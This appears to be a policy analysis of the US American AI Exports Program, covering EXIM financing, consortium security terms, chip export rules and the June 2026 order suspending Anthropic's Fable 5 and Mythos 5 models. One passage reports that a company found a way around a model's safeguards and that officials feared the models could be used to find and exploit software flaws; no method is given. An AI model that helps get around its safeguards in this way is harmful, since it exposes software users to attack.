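The law leaves EXIM little room to take Botting's advice. The bank must stop approving new financing if its default rate reaches 2 percent, and the rate was 1.023 percent at the end of fiscal 2025. On a portfolio of $34.8 billion, roughly another $340 million in missed payments would bring the rate to the limit. A default on one loan the size of EXIM's $320 million example could use up most of that margin. A Senate bill, S. 5254, would raise the limit to 4 percent and exclude up to $50 billion of support under the 2019 mandate from the calculation. These changes would help EXIM back risky AI projects more than a reserved share would, but they would also expose taxpayers to larger losses.

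IFP argues that modest guarantees, insurance and studies can still be enough to win sales in contested markets, especially where Chinese firms have state support. IAPS adds that even partial financing from EXIM could change what exporters do. Commerce could use that influence to steer a company toward a country it would otherwise have ignored. These effects are a better argument for the program's financing than any comparison of totals, but the argument depends on the agencies turning down companies that would have made the sale anyway.

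China's lending strengthens the case. The Congressional Research Service reports that China provided $24 billion in medium- and long-term export credit in 2025, almost five times the American total. EXIM's *2025 Competitiveness Report* (2026) puts the American figure at $5.1 billion, which moved the bank from tenth to seventh place in the world. EXIM must also follow international limits on interest rates and repayment periods that China has not accepted. However, these totals cover every industry, and the largest lender was Italy, so they do not show how often American AI companies lose sales because of Chinese credit.

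### No known loans yet, and a charter about to expire

None of the 33 designated packages appears to have received a federal loan, guarantee or insurance policy yet. EXIM's page on the initiative lists no completed deals. This is to be expected, because Commerce announced the designations less than three weeks ago and each deal needs a buyer, a credit review and, for controlled chips, a licence.

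EXIM may soon be unable to approve new loans. Congress last renewed its charter in 2019, and it expires on 31 December 2026. *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on 1 December that legislators still had to decide whether to extend the charter or close the bank. If the charter lapses, EXIM can manage its existing loans but generally cannot approve new ones. DFC could continue, but it is a poor substitute for EXIM in supporting sales to richer countries.

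Renewal has support in both parties. *Warner, Cramer Introduce Legislation Reauthorizing EXIM for 10 Years* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) announced a bill from a Democrat and a Republican that would give the bank its longest extension ever. The White House seems to want a more ambitious package built around priority industries, according to *Energy Considerations for EXIM Reauthorization* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Another Senate bill would raise EXIM's ceiling to $205 billion. Opponents call the bank corporate welfare and say it distorts private markets.

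Congress let EXIM's charter lapse for five months in 2015. For nearly four years starting that July, its board also had too few members to vote on large deals. The board now has three voting members, the minimum it needs for those votes. If one left, staff could still approve transactions below $25 million, but a loan for a large data center would have to wait for a new member or, after 120 days, for a temporary board.

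## Security terms and the conflict with export controls

A consortium must meet the security terms of the April 2026 call to join the program's menu. If it ships advanced chips, it must also comply with export controls, which the government can change at short notice. Some critics think the call's terms are too loose. Others say the controls have become so unpredictable that foreign buyers will hesitate to depend on American AI.

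### What the April call requires

Under the call's firmest security rule, the International Trade Administration bars members, subcontractors and local partners from countries of concern, as well as firms elsewhere that are majority-owned by such a country, its companies or its citizens. The rule would exclude a Brazilian installer with a 60 percent Chinese owner from a consortium, but not one with a 40 percent Chinese owner.

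The rule for products in the hardware layer is looser. Applicants must disclose any product or service that comes from a country-of-concern company, "whether a consortium member or not". That wording is hard to reconcile with the ban, since such a company cannot be a member. The most sensible reading is that the ban covers firms working on the project and the disclosure rule covers goods from further back in the supply chain. If an American server maker used Chinese power supplies, the consortium would have to disclose them but could still apply. But the call does not define "subcontractor", and a Chinese firm that both sells and installs cooling equipment might count as one.

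The law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the program in its full title as excluding Chinese companies and technologies. That is right for companies and for Chinese open-weight models, but too strong for hardware, because the call for proposals sets no separate limit on Chinese parts and does not explain when Commerce would object to them.

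Commerce may also find it hard to check compliance with the ban. Applicants must describe the largest outside suppliers in some layers, but they generally don't have to name subcontractors or local partners outside the consortium. A small local contractor with a Chinese owner could escape notice unless the anchor member looked for it.

The anchor member must describe the package's privacy and cybersecurity measures and the standards they meet. Commerce compares them with two publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or with similar frameworks suited to the target market. One is a general guide to managing cyber risk. The other, Special Publication 800-53B, sets low, moderate and high levels of protection for US government systems. The call does not specify which level a package should reach, so proposals for a hospital system and a defense ministry system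 could cite the same publication but offer very different protection.

Applicants must also list the products, destinations and uses that might fall under export controls, and describe how they will comply. They do not have to know who the final user will be yet. The call does not require a data center operator to check who rents its machines, keep records of their use or confirm where its chips are. It also does not provide for inspections after designation.

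### The case for minimum safeguards

IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that Commerce require customer checks, cybersecurity measures and protection against chip smuggling as baseline safeguards in packages with large amounts of computing power. It argues that such power could support new military capabilities, and that a company that sells chips outright loses track of them after export.

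IFP bases its proposal on an existing BIS scheme for data centers, the Data Center Validated End User program. Operators in the scheme verify their customers, document how they use the machines and report on compliance, which IFP says responsible firms already do. For riskier destinations, IFP suggests adding technology that confirms a chip's location, which Nvidia has already built into its Blackwell chips. Small orders would face few restrictions. BIS could review licences faster for packages that meet the terms, which would give companies something in return for the extra cost.

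CNAS (2025) also recommends that American participants follow national security safeguards scaled to their place in the stack. A company running a large data center would have heavier duties than one supplying a crop-disease application. This is sensible because applying the same terms to every company would burden small software firms without making chips more secure.

The call leaves most of this work to export licensing, which designation does not replace. This has a practical advantage, because officials reviewing a licence know the buyer, the chips and the site, while those reviewing a standing package may know none of them.

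Licences can also carry detailed terms, such as the BIS conditions for certain chip sales to China that the Federal Register (2026) published in January. Buyers must screen customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list remote users in several countries, including China. These terms are stricter than anything in the April call.

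But licensing protects only sales that need a licence. When consortia applied to the program, chips for Brazil did not need one in practice, and a Chinese company could legally rent computing power from many data centers abroad. The November rule has since closed much of that gap. Minimum security terms would now add the most protection where no licence is needed, such as at an American company's own data center in Brazil. They could also help protect model weights, which a thief could copy, because the November rule removed the export-control category that covered them.

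### The June order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, while the program was still taking applications, Lutnick ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, which it had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners.

The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

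An administration official explained the government's reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another company had reported a way around Mythos's safeguards, and officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Officials worried that attackers could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

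Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring access, disputed this account. It understood that the reported bypass concerned Fable 5, and said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which made the government's case hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

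Lutnick eased the order in two steps. On 26 June the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. That was also the last day to apply to the program. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to powerful new models and to share information about serious attempts to bypass its safeguards.

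Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity and working with the government on future models.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. Commerce had long held that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no code or controlled technology was transferred. The June letter treated such use of a model as an export. Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic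 customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

### What the order did to the export offer

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the order showed the program's strategy was "no longer relevant" to government decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An unnamed industry source said foreign customers will be slower to commit to American AI if they think Washington can turn it off.

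The White House said it was trying to "balance" innovation and national security. Its best argument is that a short interruption was better than letting hostile governments use a powerful hacking tool before American agencies were ready. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. Evidence of a threat from China or Russia does not by itself explain why a hospital in Canada also had to lose access.

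Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution makes the fullest case that the order damaged the program. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the order with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After the leaks, foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology, and distrust lasted even after the Obama administration introduced reforms. Kerry argues that the June order likewise treated allies as adversaries. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, called the order "another wake-up call".

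The comparison is useful, though the June order raised the fear of being cut off rather than the fear of spying that followed Snowden's leaks. Kerry also notes that 46 countries are funding about 135 national AI projects, which shows how many governments want alternatives. But many of the projects probably began before June, so the figure doesn't measure the order's effect.

American companies do not seem to have lost interest, since applications far exceeded expectations even though the order came in the last weeks of the application window. This is only weak evidence, because many consortia had probably done most of the work on their applications by then.

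Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the order could be a "one-off", but he also said companies would need a backup in case part of their stack became unavailable. For a designated package, that could mean a contract naming a second model. A clinic using Fable 5 in June could have switched to an older Anthropic model, perhaps with worse results, while a downloaded open-weight model would have kept running.

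OpenAI was affected too. At the government's request, it limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch, Sobhan reports. This didn't interrupt a service customers already had, because the model was a new release, but it gave foreign buyers another reason to doubt that they would get the newest American models on time.

At the G7 summit in France, Lutnick proposed giving allies who were "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. Advance approval would be better than a sudden cutoff, but it would reassure buyers only if Washington limited its power to withdraw that approval, and the 30 June letter did the opposite.

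### The November chip rule

On 16 November, the day Commerce announced the 33 designations, BIS filed a rule that tightened controls on advanced chips. The rule took effect three days later. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The conflict with the program therefore extends beyond a disagreement within Commerce.

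The rule mainly targets rented computing power. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, even for a site outside China (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026), but they could rent time on the same chips in someone else's data center. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion.

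Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked data centers.

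The duty continues after delivery. If a data center later starts renting that much power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or posts for users. Otherwise, it will consider applications case by case.

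The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Commerce can add countries, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

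Finally, BIS formally ended the Biden administration's 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and which the current administration had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The new approach is less strict for most buyers than that rule would have been, but a buyer in Brazil now faces stricter rules than those applied in practice a month ago.

### A package for Brazil or Indonesia

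BIS now treats Brazil and Indonesia, which IFP considers priority markets, as smuggling risks. A country can be both, and IFP called Indonesia a known transit point for chips and wanted extra safeguards there. But a consortium that chose either market by the June deadline did so before BIS published the new requirement.

The effect depends on who receives the chips:

| Package for Indonesia | Effect of the five-country rule |
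|---|---|
| An American company installs chips in its own data center there | No licence if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
| An Indonesian company or ministry buys the chips | Licence required |
| Indonesian customers use American cloud services hosted in the United States | No chips go to Indonesia, so no licence under this part of the rule |

The separate limit on renting power to Chinese companies applies to an Indonesian data center whoever owns it.

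The rule therefore favors American ownership, which fits IFP's preference for American-run cloud services. But it disadvantages buyers who want to own their infrastructure, and they may be the most likely to consider a Chinese offer. An Indonesian national champion could lead the hardware layer under the program's special exception and still have to wait for a licence that an American competitor would not need.

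Designation could help, because ITA offers priority review of related licence applications. That benefit mattered little to a Brazilian buyer before November, but it could now save time. It could also help with financing, since EXIM expects Commerce to approve the licences before the parties sign a loan. But faster review is useful only if BIS is willing to approve the sale.

IFP had warned that a sudden change in controls could delay projects and add costs, and argued for building safeguards into packages from the start. The November rule strengthens that argument, because a consortium that had already identified its customers' parent companies would have much of the information the rule requires. It would still need a licence to sell chips to an Indonesian ministry, but it could make a better case for one.

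### Qatar's direct agreement

The US Department of Commerce announced a chip agreement with Qatar a week after BIS filed the rule, and will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips under it through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar run by American companies.

Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compares the chip limits for Israel and Qatar with the 2025 approvals for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which allowed up to 35,000 chips each. Qatar's maximum is more than eight times as high. Before the 2025 approvals, the US government had blocked major sales of such chips to the Gulf because it feared they would end up in China.

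Commerce says the Qatar agreement has "rigorous" security requirements, including controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities. BIS will monitor compliance. The requirements resemble the safeguards IFP wants for the program and show that the administration will attach such terms to a large sale. But Commerce's announcement does not specify how often BIS will inspect the sites, which customers the operators must refuse or what happens if someone breaks the rules.

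A government able to negotiate directly can get an advance commitment from Commerce to authorize chip exports, which the program does not offer. Commerce has agreed to authorize a stated number of chips for Qatar over a set period. An Indonesian ministry that chose a designated package would still have to wait for a licence decision on its own order.
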